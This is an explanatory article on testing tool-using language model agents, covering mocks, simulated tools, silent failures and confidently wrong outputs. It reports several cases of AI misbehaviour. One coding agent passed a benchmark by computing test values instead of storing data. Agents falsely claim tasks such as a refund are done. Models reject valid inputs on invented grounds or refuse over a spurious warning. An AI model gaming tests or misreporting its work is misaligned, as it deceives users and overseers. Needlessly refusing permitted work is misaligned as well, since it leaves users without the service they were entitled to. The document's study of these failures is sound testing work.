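# Testing language model agents that use tools: unit tests, simulated tools, live runs, and finding confidently wrong outputs

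## What is being tested and how it can go wrong

A language model on its own produces text and cannot open a mailbox or change a database record. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read from or act on an external system. It runs in a loop in which the model outputs a tool call, a program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model either calls another tool or answers. An agent's mistakes can outlast the conversation, for instance as a deleted meeting or a refund that was never sent.

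Testing an agent means finding out whether the agent and its tools do what the user asked. Some of the agent's behaviour comes from ordinary code, which a programmer can read line by line, and some comes from a model, whose output may differ between two runs on the same input. The harness is the software around the model that parses its output, runs the tools, keeps the memory and applies the rules. Anthropic's engineering post *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together. If either one is replaced, earlier results may no longer hold.

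### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an employee asks an assistant with access to the company's Gmail account how many messages a client sent in March. The correct answer is 240.

The harness sends the model the question and a list of available tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself and never receives the code behind a tool, only the schema and, later, the result. If the description omits that the tool stops after 100 messages, the model is unlikely to find out unless it infers a limit from receiving exactly 100.

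The model answers with a tool call, a short piece of structured text:

```json
{
  "name": "search_messages",
  "arguments": {
    "query": "from:orders@client.example after:2026/03/01 before:2026/04/01"
  }
}
```

The model made every decision behind those few lines. It searched instead of guessing, interpreted "March" as March 2026, and interpreted "the client" as one address, although the client's accountant may well write from another.

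The harness, which is ordinary code, then parses the call, looks up the function with that name and runs it. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, breaks the exchange into five steps: the application sends a request that lists the tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs the function, the application sends a second request with the output, and the model returns a final response or more tool calls.

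Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools that a server offers. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes how a host application contains the model and runs one client for each server it connects to. The client asks the server for its list of tools and later forwards the model's calls. MCP standardises this exchange, but the model still picks the tool and the arguments, and code still does the rest.

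The next component is the wrapper, the code between the agent and the service's programming interface (API). In an MCP set-up, it is usually part of the server. It turns the model's arguments into a web request that Gmail accepts, reads the reply and passes on part of it. A programmer decided which part to pass on, whether to fetch further pages and how to handle errors before the employee typed the question.

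The API returns 100 messages per reply by default and at most 500, according to Google's reference page for this request, *Method: users.messages.list*. When more messages match, the reply includes a page token, which the caller must send back to get the next batch. The total given in the reply is only an estimate. Each entry consists of two identifiers, so the caller must make another request to get a message's subject line. The API leaves out spam and deleted messages unless the caller asks for them. The mailbox behind the API holds 240 messages.

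The wrapper returns a result, and the harness appends it to the conversation. The model then decides whether the result is enough and how to word the answer.

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) describes much the same chain for scientific databases, using "tool" to include the underlying database, and notes that information can be lost at any boundary while the response remains technically successful. The final answer does not show where the loss occurred. If the assistant replies that the client sent nothing in March, the model may have searched for the wrong address, Gmail may have been unreachable, or the wrapper may have received a malformed reply from Gmail and had no check to catch it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) warns against labelling all of these "tool failure", because the single label hides both the cause and the remedy.

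### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure is a tool failure that comes with an error message. For example, if the login to Gmail has expired, Gmail rejects the request and the wrapper passes the error on to the model, which can then tell the employee or try something else.

However, an error message can exist in the system without reaching the agent. The MCP specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines two kinds of error. A tool execution error is an ordinary reply with an error flag and a text that the model can act on, such as a note that a departure date must lie in the future. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for example because it named a tool that does not exist. Under the specification, client programs should pass tool execution errors to the model and may pass on protocol errors, but the documentation of the official TypeScript kit,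 Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes a protocol error as one that the model never sees. A programmer who reads the logs may therefore find a fault that was never reported to the agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, classifies failures by whether an error text reaches the agent, which is the distinction that matters for the agent's behaviour.

In a silent failure, the call appears to succeed, but the result is wrong, incomplete or unusable. Kraishan's examples keep the type and shape of the real value but alter its content, by changing a number or removing an element from a list. Singh and colleagues count a failure as silent only if nobody adequately discloses the limitation to the agent or user further down the chain. Under their definition, a reply of "first 100 messages, more exist" would be incomplete but not a silent failure. This matters to whoever has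 to fix the wrapper, because disclosing the gap may be much less work than closing it.

*An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017), a paper about ordinary software, had already distinguished failures that a system detects and reports from crashes, silent failures and "self-healed" failures, which the system masks before the user notices. Its example of a silent failure is a flight simulator that models the flight conditions imprecisely, which only someone with specific knowledge of the simulator would detect. *Tools Fail* (2024) applied the idea to language models and objected to the common assumption that errors come with an explicit signal. Agents can have self-healed failures too. If a wrapper times out, retries and succeeds, neither the model nor the employee learns that the first attempt failed.

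Owotogbe and colleagues point out that an MCP server can compile, start and conform to its specification but still deliver the wrong service. They mention settings that a server accepts but does not enforce. In the mailbox example, the model might set an argument called `max_results` to 500, and the server might accept the value without an error while the wrapper still requests the default 100.

Sometimes the wrapper itself hides an error that the API reported. The sample program in Google's *List Gmail messages* catches an API error and prints it on the screen, which is reasonable for a demonstration run by hand. If a developer copied that code unchanged into a wrapper, it would print the error to a screen that nobody watches, and the agent would receive an empty result. The sample also lists only the first page of messages.

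### How a silent failure becomes a confident answer

That second habit is enough to make the count wrong. A wrapper written this way sends the search to Gmail and gets back 100 entries and a page token, as the API's documentation says it will. The wrapper counts the entries, discards the token and returns "100 messages found", with no error flag. If the tool has an output schema, the result satisfies it, because the schema constrains only the form of the result, not whether 100 is the right number. The model reads the result and writes that the client sent 100 messages in March. The employee who asked doesn't know the real number, so they have no particular reason to doubt the answer.

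Singh and colleagues call this growth "silent amplification". In their own example, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent describes them as "the records". A page limit is harmless at the API, where every competent caller expects one, but the user receives the partial result as a claim about the whole mailbox.

The employee has received a confidently wrong output, which is a wrong answer or report given with no sign of doubt. "Confidently" describes the wording, not the probabilities the model computed internally.

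Whether the model is at fault depends on the tool result it received. Here it received only "100 messages found", so it accurately reported a wrong result. If the wrapper had passed the page token along, the model would have been at fault for ignoring a sign that there were more pages. The model can also misreport a correct result, for example by writing 204 when the wrapper fetches every page and returns 240. Both errors look the same to the employee, who sees only a plain sentence with a number in it. But the first calls for a change to the wrapper, and the second for a different prompt, a different model or a harness that copies the figure into the answer itself. A tester can't tell which repair is needed from the final answers alone, so the log has to contain the raw tool results as well.

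When an agent reports on its own actions, it can produce a false success, in which it says that a task is done but the system's records show that it is not. Suppose the employee next asks the assistant to put a "Q1 review" label on all of the client's March messages. The assistant labels only the 100 that it found, then says that every message now has the label. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card while the database holds no record of it. Advani calls the opposite an "honest failure", in which the agent admits that it could not finish. An honest failure also leaves the task unfinished, but somebody knows to finish it. The assistant's earlier wrong count is confidently wrong but not a false success, because the assistant never claimed to have changed anything.

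### Four kinds of test

Tests of an agent differ in how much of the chain is real.

A unit test automatically checks one piece of code in isolation, using mocks in place of the parts around it. Mocks return replies fixed by the tester. A unit test of the wrapper runs the wrapper's real code with imitation Gmail replies, and a unit test of the harness uses imitation model replies too. In a July 2026 article on testing agents, the software company Red Hat describes a hypothetical agent that passes all its unit tests but, in use, starts a web search every time someone writes "Hello". The code is correct, but the model made the wrong decision, and the tests did not exercise that decision because they used canned responses in place of the model. OpenAI's guide includes a mock function for sending email that prints its inputs, sends nothing and returns the status "sent". This is useful for trying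 out the loop, but the function would return "sent" even for an address that does not exist.

Tests with simulated tools run the real model against a working imitation of the service. Testers may build the imitation from recordings, write it as code, or have another language model generate the replies. Unlike a mock with one fixed reply, a good simulated mailbox can return results for a search the tester did not foresee and keep track of changes, such as a label the agent has just added to a message.

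In a live run, the agent's calls reach the actual service. The run can use a test account, where the model, the wrapper and the API are real and only the contents of the mailbox are made up. It can also use a real account, where everything is real, including the people who receive whatever the agent sends.

Making a test more realistic doesn't guarantee that it will reveal the missing 140 messages. A mock that returns three messages never reaches the page limit. A simulated mailbox reaches it only if its builder copied Gmail's paging, and a test account only if it contains more than 100 matching messages. The error does occur in the real account, but it may go unnoticed because nobody knows the correct number.

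### An independent source of truth

Each of these tests therefore needs a correct answer obtained independently of the chain under test. Calling the same wrapper again returns 100 again, and the matching numbers look like confirmation. Gmail's total is also unsuitable because it is only an estimate. In a test account, the best source is the tester's own list of the messages they put there. In a real account, someone has to count the messages another way, perhaps with a script that follows every page token or from an export of the mailbox. They also have to decide which messages count, since the employee may or may not want to include messages from the client that went to spam.

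The system's records show whether an agent's action succeeded. Anthropic's post on evaluations distinguishes the transcript of a run, which may end with "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. A state check compares the records after a run with what they should be.

Some services do not let anyone make that comparison. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) distinguishes what happened in the outside world from what the software observed of it, which may be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". In its example, an invoice payment goes through but the acknowledgment gets lost, so the software has no confirmed outcome. If it pays again, it pays twice. If it assumes success in a case where the payment actually failed, the invoice stays open. A timeout here would be a loud but misleading failure,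 because the error message arrives although the payment worked. A tester who treats every error message as proof that nothing happened will get such cases wrong. With email, the tester can usually find out by checking the sent folder. But if a payment service offers no way to query a payment's status, neither the agent nor a program that checks its work through the same interface can tell whether the payment went through.

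## Unit tests: what to check in the code and what a pass shows

Because mocks replace the model and the outside service, unit tests need no network connection or paid model calls, and a developer can run hundreds of them after every change. Results also stay the same until the code or the test changes, which isn't guaranteed when a test calls a live model. When a unit test fails, the fault is in the few lines it ran or in the test itself, whereas a wrong final answer from the whole agent could come from any layer between the question and the mailbox.

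### What to check in the tool and the harness

For the mailbox tool, argument tests should confirm that the search text and a `max_results` of 500 reach the outgoing request unchanged, and that the wrapper rejects a `max_results` of −5. Parsing tests should include replies that are valid but awkward. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a fault in which a language model service returned null in a text field. The interface allowed null, but downstream code assumed a string and failed.

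Error handling needs a test for each error that Gmail can return, such as an expired login or too many requests. The wrapper should set the error flag and pass on a message that the model can act on. It should never return an empty list instead, because the model will interpret that as "no messages". Paging needs a mock that returns several pages, with no page token on the last one. If the assistant may read mail but not delete it, a test should attempt a deletion and check that the wrapper refuses before sending any request.

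In tests of the harness, the mock replaces the model. The tester writes tool calls that a model might produce, including broken JSON, a call to a tool that does not exist, a missing argument and two calls in one reply. The test checks whether the harness reported the error to the model, matched each result to the right call, stopped at its step limit and kept passwords out of the saved log. Passing these tests does not show how often a real model makes such mistakes.

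### A passing test of a faulty tool

Here is the mailbox wrapper that stops at the first page, reduced to its essentials, with a unit test:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def search_messages(gmail, query):
    reply = gmail.list_messages(q=query)
    return f"{len(reply['messages'])} messages found"

def test_search_messages():
    gmail = Mock()
    gmail.list_messages.return_value = {
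        "messages": [
            {"id": "m1", "threadId": "t1"},
            {"id": "m2", "threadId": "t2"},
            {"id": "m3", "threadId": "t3"},
        ]
    }
    result = search_messages(gmail, "from:orders@client.example")
    assert result == "3 messages found"
```

The test runs every line of the wrapper and passes, but its mock returns only three entries and no page token. In the real mailbox, the same code reports 100 messages instead of 240, because it hits a limit that the mock is too small to reach.

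The mock and the wrapper, quite possibly written by the same person, are both based on the assumption that Gmail sends everything in one reply. The test checks the wrapper against the mock. It would catch a mistake in implementing that assumption, such as counting the wrong field, but it never contacts Gmail, so a pass is not evidence about how Gmail behaves. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, point out that mocks guarantee success only if they match the real implementation, and that the two can drift apart as the real code changes. The test will keep passing even after the mock has become inaccurate.

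A tester who has read Google's reference page can write a better test. The mock could return 100 entries and a page token, then another 100 and a second token, then 40 and no token, and the test could expect "240 messages found". The wrapper above fails that test. So a unit test can catch the paging fault, but mainly when its author already knows about paging, and that author would probably have written the wrapper correctly. Copying a real Gmail reply into the mock, instead of typing one from memory, helps because the reply to a large search contains a page token, which may lead someone to ask what it is for.

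### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that apply here. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in the real world. ("Model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model.) One of the paper's examples of a model gap is a test with a stub, a simple stand-in for an API, that ignores the API's rate limits. The three-message mock creates the same kind of gap. The mailbox tool also has a requirement gap if nobody wrote down whether the count should include messages that went to spam. A wrapper that follows every page could then accurately count the wrong set of messages.

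Krentsel and colleagues distinguish both from the evaluation gap, where code breaks a written requirement under conditions that the test environment covers but still passes the test. The mailbox test has this gap too. Its mock returns the same three messages whatever the wrapper sends, so a wrapper that dropped the search text and asked for the whole mailbox would still pass. Adding a line to assert that the query reached `list_messages` would fix that. Better tests can narrow an evaluation gap and a formal proof can close it, but neither helps with an unwritten requirement or a wrong assumption about Gmail.

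Ion Stoica, a co-author of the paper, described an extreme case in a talk that Lorica (2026) recounts in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*. A coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed the tests, but it no longer stored the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the new code calculated each value when the benchmark read it.

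The requirements left out the need to store whatever values a client supplies, which must have seemed too obvious to write down. A formula could reproduce the test values, but not real data. Krentsel and colleagues argue that fixing one of these gaps leaves the other open. Unpredictable test values would make the benchmark more realistic, but the storage requirement would still be missing.

Letting a coding agent revise a wrapper until its tests pass carries the same risk on a smaller scale. A function that always returns "3 messages found" without checking Gmail would pass the mailbox test.

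### How thoroughly developers test their harnesses

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the existing tests of ten widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw, OpenHands and Browser Use. It focused mainly on the harness code that depends on model output, because that code must handle whatever the model writes.

To isolate the model-dependent code, they built an analysis program that finds every place where the harness receives a reply from a model and follows the reply through the code. The program marks each line that uses the reply or a value derived from it, and each line whose execution depends on such a value, until it finds nothing new to mark. In the mailbox assistant, it would mark the lines that parse the call to `search_messages` and look up the function, but not the code that loads the account settings at the start. In the ten agents,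 model-dependent code made up 22% of the lines on average but 32% of the branches, which are the alternative paths at each decision.

Line coverage is the share of lines that at least one test runs. For model-dependent code it averaged 44%, ranging from 5% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% in Kimi Code, a coding agent. But a test can run a faulty line without failing, as with the mailbox wrapper, which miscounts the mail despite having 100% line coverage.

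Mutation testing addresses that weakness. A program plants a small fault in the code, for example by changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and reruns the tests. If a test that passed on the original code now fails, the tests have "killed" this mutant. The mutation score, which is the proportion of mutants killed, averaged 34% for the model-dependent code. Roughly 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but no test failed. Even Kimi Code's tests, which ran 93% of the lines, killed only 71% of the mutants.

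Mutation testing would expose one weakness in the mailbox wrapper's test. A mutant that replaces the query with nothing would still pass the test, showing the developer that the test never checks the query. Mutation testing would not reveal the missing pages, because it only alters existing code and this wrapper has no paging code.

Coverage also varied with what the code was for. In a random sample of 700 decision points, the tests exercised every outcome in 26% of cases and no outcome in 50%. Decisions about handling tool calls were fully covered most often, at 38%, compared with 18% for decisions about feedback from actions and 18% for those about error recovery. These low figures are worrying because these parts of the harness have to deal with bad results and error messages when tools fail. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow explicit schemas,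 whereas recovery depends on what has already happened in the run.

All ten projects used mocks extensively, so mocks alone don't explain why some did much better. Kimi Code's developers had built a shared kit, with helpers that construct valid model replies, scripted fake models that play through a whole exchange, and local servers that imitate the model provider. OpenClaw's mocks were more ad hoc, so developers testing something deep in the harness had to rebuild the surrounding setup each time. Its tests covered 57% of the model-dependent lines. Comparing two projects can't establish the cause, but a shared kit takes little effort to copy.

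### Whether better tests find real bugs

Mutants are artificial faults, and untested code may work perfectly well, so these findings may not show any harm. To address this, Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write unit tests for model-dependent code that the existing tests miss. They instruct the model to keep mocks faithful to how the harness's components exchange data. The model can also look up the definition of any class or function it needs to imitate, so it doesn't have to guess which fields a tool call contains.

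The researchers ran HarnessTester on 100 functions from each codebase and inspected the failures by hand. They found 122 real bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. The developers had confirmed 69 of those by the time the paper was submitted. Generating the tests cost about $82 in total.

One of the bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It saves a history of its actions to a file and masks passwords and other secrets there. The masking worked on ordinary text and simple lists but skipped lists inside other lists. The generated test saved a history with a made-up credential in such a nested list, and the credential appeared in the file in plain text. The test needed only an action history in a valid format, not a live model or a website. The developers have since fixed the bug.

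In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues collected 250 old bugs from the ten projects and gave HarnessTester the names of the functions or classes that developers had changed to fix each one. A test counted as a catch if it failed on the faulty version, passed on the repaired one and, on manual review, had exposed the same bug. HarnessTester caught 43 of the 250, or 17%. The best existing test generators caught 2, and a version of HarnessTester without the guidance on faithful mocks caught 15. These bugs are probably harder to catch than average, because the researchers kept only those that the projects' own tests had missed. Still, HarnessTester missed 207 bugs even though its tests targeted the right code. A team that adds generated tests should expect them to find some real faults and miss many others.

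HarnessTester also produced seven false alarms among the old bugs. Some came from mocks that the real harness would not produce, such as a tool call without its required command field. An inaccurate mock can therefore make correct code fail as well as let faulty code pass.

### Mocks written by coding agents

Coding agents now write many of these tests. If the same agent writes both the wrapper and the mock, it can build the same mistaken belief about Gmail into both, as a human programmer can. A second agent that reviews the work from the same description may miss the error. Krentsel and colleagues argue that extra reviewers who rely on the same requirements and assumptions add scrutiny but no new evidence about the real environment.

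Hora and Robbes measured how often coding agents use mocks. They examined 1.25 million commits made in 2025 in 2,168 repositories that contained configuration files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed test files, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest.

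Some of that difference could come from the kinds of projects where people use agents, so Hora and Robbes also compared commits within the same repositories. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others, which they class as a small effect. In 282 repositories with less agent activity, the difference was negligible.

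These numbers can't settle whether agents produce over-mocked tests, which is the question in the paper's title. The researchers identified mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names used in test code. They did not check whether a mock misrepresented the real component or whether the test would have been better without it. Some of the "other" commits may also contain unlabelled agent work. The numbers do support a modest tendency for agents to add mocks more often, and each added mock is another assumption that somebody should check against the real service.

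Developers can give coding agents rules about mocking. Browser Use's instruction file reads "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" and makes an exception only for the language model. Hora and Robbes still found two agent commits there that seemed to mock something other than the model. Home Assistant, a home automation project, tells agents to mock external APIs with realistic data. For a mailbox tool, Home Assistant's approach is more practical, because a test that contacts Gmail every time loses the speed and exact repeatability that make unit tests useful. A team could require every Gmail mock to start from a saved real reply.

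### Faults at the boundaries between components

Two studies of public bug reports show what goes wrong in MCP servers, which contain many wrappers. Owotogbe and colleagues classified 833 discussions of runtime faults. The largest group, at 23%, concerned how servers declare and run tools and pass on their results. Mismatches between data and schemas made up 18%, and faults in state and configuration 17%. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, assigned 419 labels to 407 issues, since some issues involved more than one fault. Faults between the server and its tools received 32% of the labels, faults between the server and the host application 29%, and faults in the server's own setup and environment 27%. Ordinary programming mistakes and user errors accounted for only 5%.

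The studies differ partly because Owotogbe and colleagues excluded build and environment errors, which Taraghi and colleagues kept. Both studies depend on what developers chose to report publicly. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that their counts describe the cases they collected, not how common each fault is in MCP servers generally.

Neither study tested whether unit tests would have caught the faults. Going by the descriptions that Taraghi and colleagues give, the prospects vary a good deal:

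| Fault | Labels (of 419) | What a unit test can do |
|---|---:|---|
| A tool's declared arguments differ from those it receives or accepts | 14 | Catch it by calling the code with arguments that the schema allows and forbids |
| A tool's response is too large or badly divided | 7 | Catch it if the mock returns a large enough reply |
| The tool is misconfigured for an outside API or client | 17 | Catch it only if the mock enforces the other side's real rules |
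| The tool logs success but the action has no effect | 5 | Catch an ignored argument, but not a service that failed to act |
| The tool lacks permissions or applies access rules wrongly | 11 | Check refusals in the code, but not the real account's rights |
| Software packages are missing or incompatible, or the operating system differs | 70 | Mostly miss it, because the test runs where the server already works |
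| Host and server disagree about how or when to connect | 45 | Mostly miss it, because the test usually starts neither |

Unit tests mostly miss the two largest groups of faults in the table, because a unit test isolates one component and these faults appear only when two components interact.

Owotogbe and colleagues describe an API gateway, a program that passes requests between clients and services, with two logging plugins. Each plugin had a setting for whether to record response bodies, which was false in one and true in the other. In the code they shared, the true setting overrode the false one, so the gateway kept recording bodies that the first plugin was supposed to leave out. A unit test that loaded either plugin alone would probably have passed.

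*Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes MCP servers as "integration-boundary software", whose code can be valid on its own and still fail once it is connected to a client. For example, a server may write its log to standard output, which in some set-ups also carries MCP messages. The logging and messaging code each work on their own, but the host receives a mixture it cannot parse. Across 221 issues with verified fixes, the median fix changed two files and 59 lines, so a repair often extends beyond the single function that a unit test would examine.

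A slightly larger test can catch some of these faults without a model or a Gmail account. It starts the real server, sends it MCP messages and reads the replies. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest checking that the server rejects calls to tools it never declared, refuses requests until it has finished initialising, and reports timeouts as structured errors. To catch faults that depend on changes inside the mailbox, a test needs a stateful imitation of Gmail or Gmail itself.

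Once one of those tests has exposed a fault, a unit test is often the best way to stop it from coming back. If a run against a large test mailbox shows that Gmail splits its results across three pages, the tester can save the three replies and use them as the mock in a permanent test. If a person or a coding agent later changes the wrapper so that it drops the second page, the test will fail within seconds and show which function is responsible.

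## Simulated tools: how they are built and how faithful they are

A simulated mailbox has to handle searches its builder did not foresee and reflect changes the agent made earlier. How well it does both depends on whether the builder replays recorded replies, codes a replica with its own database, or has a language model generate the replies.

### Replaying recorded replies

A replay simulator stores real calls with their replies and returns the stored reply when the agent makes the same call. A tester could record the search for the client's March messages, with all three pages of results, and replay it. But if the agent lists the end date before the start date in an otherwise identical query, an exact-match lookup finds nothing, although Gmail would treat the two searches as the same.

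Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, handle such near misses with a language model. They had a model explore 993 tools on 240 MCP servers and stored every call and reply. When an agent later makes a call that exactly matches a stored one, their simulator returns the stored reply. Otherwise, it retrieves the most similar stored calls and passes them to a language model. If the new call means the same as a stored one, for instance because it only makes a search term plural, the model returns the stored reply. If only a detail differs, such as a request for CSV instead of JSON, the model writes a new reply based on the stored ones. If the call asks for something else, the model returns an error.

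Replay has no built-in way to track changes the agent makes, so the recorded search returns the same unlabelled messages before and after the agent labels them. Firefly avoided this problem by keeping only servers that keep no state between calls and need no login, which rules out a personal mailbox on both counts.

### Coding a replica

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) includes replicas of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. Each replica is a program that accepts the same kinds of web request as the real service and keeps its records in a small database. When the agent adds a label to a message, the program updates the database, and the next search uses the updated records. The program can also handle searches its developers did not anticipate, because it runs each search on the messages in the database. Calls to operations that nobody has coded fail.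 The Gmail replica covers 62 of the 67 operations in Gmail's API, and the Slack replica covers 45 of 83.

The database also makes scoring simple. ClawsBench saves a snapshot before each run, checks the state afterwards, and restores the snapshot for the next run.

A replica can contain the same wrong assumptions as a mock. To find them, Li and colleagues recorded 169 requests and replies from real accounts and wrote 328 tests that compare the replicas with the recordings. They found 11 recurring kinds of bug. In the most common, the replica returned a complete record after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. In another, the replica returned a field as null where the real service left it out. A wrapper that relied on the extra fields would work on the replica but might crash on the real service. The team fixed all 11 kinds before testing any agents and wrote down 65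 quirks of the real APIs.

These tests mostly compare the structure of replies, such as their fields and value types, and the side effects of changes. Passing them is only weak evidence that a complicated search would return the same messages as Gmail.

Coding replicas by hand takes a lot of work, and a language model can do part of it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, began with valid calls that people had written for real services such as Slack, Instagram and the workplace app Lark. A language model then altered the calls to provoke errors, for example by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory arguments. The researchers ran both the valid and the altered calls on the live services from test accounts. A language model used the recorded results to write a Python program for each tool. The programs read and update a stored tree of user data, in which a user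 has calendars and a calendar has events. The recorded errors are valuable because documentation often leaves out limits that a real service enforces.

The language model writes the simulated tool's code and has no role after that. Every later run executes the same program, so any mistake in it is at least consistent, and someone can find and fix it.

### Having a language model invent replies

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a tool from its description alone. When a call arrives, fixed rules check that the tool exists and that the required arguments are present and have the right types. A language model then looks for errors the rules cannot catch, such as a company name where the tool requires a stock ticker. If the call passes, a model writes a plausible reply and updates a text summary of the state, which is used to write later replies. For example, when the agent removes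 an apple from a cart, the summary changes from "apples in cart: 3" to "apples in cart: 2".

Gecko can therefore answer almost any well-formed call, including calls nobody foresaw. It also accepts some incorrect calls. In a test on benchmark calls, the rules caught every error of form, but the language models caught only 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning.

For a mailbox, the bigger weakness is that the model simulating it has no stored messages to base its replies on. It has to make up how many messages the client sent in March and stay consistent with that number through every later search and label, which is harder to do from a short text summary than from 240 database rows.

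The approach is still attractive when there are many tools. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, simulated 281 tools from the production catalogue of Dialpad, a customer communications company. Their language model receives the tool's schema and the scenario, and the system keeps the conversation history and caches replies.

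### How closely a coded replica matches the real tool

Wang and colleagues tested their simulated version of Lark against 50 recorded interactions with the real one, covering all 14 of its tools. Half of the real interactions had succeeded and half had failed. Before each comparison, they worked out what data the real account must have contained at that moment and loaded it into the simulator. Otherwise, the simulator might have rejected a valid call because it lacked the user named in the call.

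The simulator matched the real tools on success or failure in 47 of the 50 cases (94%). It rejected two calls that had worked and accepted one that had failed. A simulator built from the documentation alone matched in only 29 cases (58%). It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to constraints the simulator made up. The simulator that used recorded calls also came much closer to the wording of the real replies. It scored 0.74 to 0.87 on four standard measures of text overlap, where 1 is the maximum, against 0.21 to 0.32 for the documentation-only version.

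The comparison is strong evidence for recording real calls, including errors, before writing a simulator. The 94% figure is less certain, because it comes from 50 cases in one app, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%. It also measures only whether the simulated and real calls agreed on success or failure, so a simulated search that returned 100 messages instead of 240 would count as agreement. A team that copies this test should also compare the returned records and test on some recordings that the simulator's author, human or machine, has not seen.

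### How well language models track changes

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can simulate tools. Its 400 cases come from 167 small software environments, such as a booking system or a fund manager's records. In each case, the model receives the environment's current state, a tool call and the tool's code, and must predict the reply and every change to the stored data. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers, and a prediction counts as right only if it matches exactly.

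They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of cases in which a model got the resulting state right depended heavily on how much was supposed to change:

| Changes to the stored data | Cases | State right, worst to best model |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% |
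| 6 | 50 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

In the 300 cases where something should have changed, the models got the state right 10% to 23% of the time. Turning on their reasoning modes raised this to only 19%–25%. The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, which are easier to predict than five unrelated edits.

Exact matching marks some of these predictions wrong for errors that no simulator could avoid without running the code. In one case, a tool checks a one-time password and updates five fields, including the time of the check. One model identified all five fields but got the time wrong by 34 seconds. Values of this kind appear in roughly a quarter of the failures with three or more changes. Even if all the failures with such values counted as successes, each of the six models with published figures would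 still have been wrong in more than half of the cases with three or more changes.

Other errors cannot be excused this way. Four models rejected a batch of valid wildlife sightings, three of them on the grounds that ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid. One of the four also refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the prompt listed it as in progress.

The reply is often correct even when the state is wrong. In the password case, six of the seven models returned the correct reply and the wrong state. Liu and colleagues report that, for four of the models, 50% to 64% of the failures with three or more changes came with a correct reply, though a breakdown in their appendix gives mostly higher figures. An agent using such a simulator would be told that its change had worked, and a later search could contradict that.

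Newer models may do better. But the models in this test had the tool's code and its complete current state, while someone who simulates Gmail from its documentation has neither Google's code nor a full record of the mailbox. The test measures how well models follow the code of synthetic tools, so even a perfect score would not show that they can closely match a live service.

### What the agent meets in a simulator

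Lu and colleagues measured how their replay simulator handled 124,765 calls from a small model at various stages of training. It returned an exact stored match for 33.1% of the calls and a stored reply chosen by the simulator's language model for 18.4%, so the agent received real recorded output about half the time. The simulator's language model wrote a new reply for 13.8% of the calls and rejected the remaining 34.7% with an error.

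Those rejections change the task. A live search service usually returns whatever it finds for an odd query, even if that is nothing. In Firefly, the same query may produce an error, which suggests to the agent that it has done something wrong. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can find a valid route that nobody recorded and have its calls rejected. They argue that this is uncommon, because 67% of the calls in failed runs differed in a major way from the recorded ones, compared with 14% in successful runs. That pattern fits their explanation, but it could also appear if the rejections themselves caused some runs to fail.

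The language model inside the simulator may also affect scores. Lu and colleagues re-scored 15 versions of their agent after replacing both the simulator's model and the model that judged the answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same versions scored 4.2 percentage points higher on average, but because both models were replaced together, it is unclear which caused the rise. The versions ranked in much the same order as before, so such scores are more reliable for comparing agents within one set-up than for measuring how good an agent is.

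Even a carefully checked replica can differ from the real service in a way that nobody thought to test. The ClawsBench replicas displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled", which real Gmail would never send. In the OpenClaw harness, GPT-5.4 refused to continue because of this warning in 39 runs across 21 tasks. The same model in another harness, Codex, saw the warning and carried on. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions of the six models on OpenClaw, at 7%, but Li and colleagues attribute part of that to the refusals, so the warning made the agent look safer than it was.

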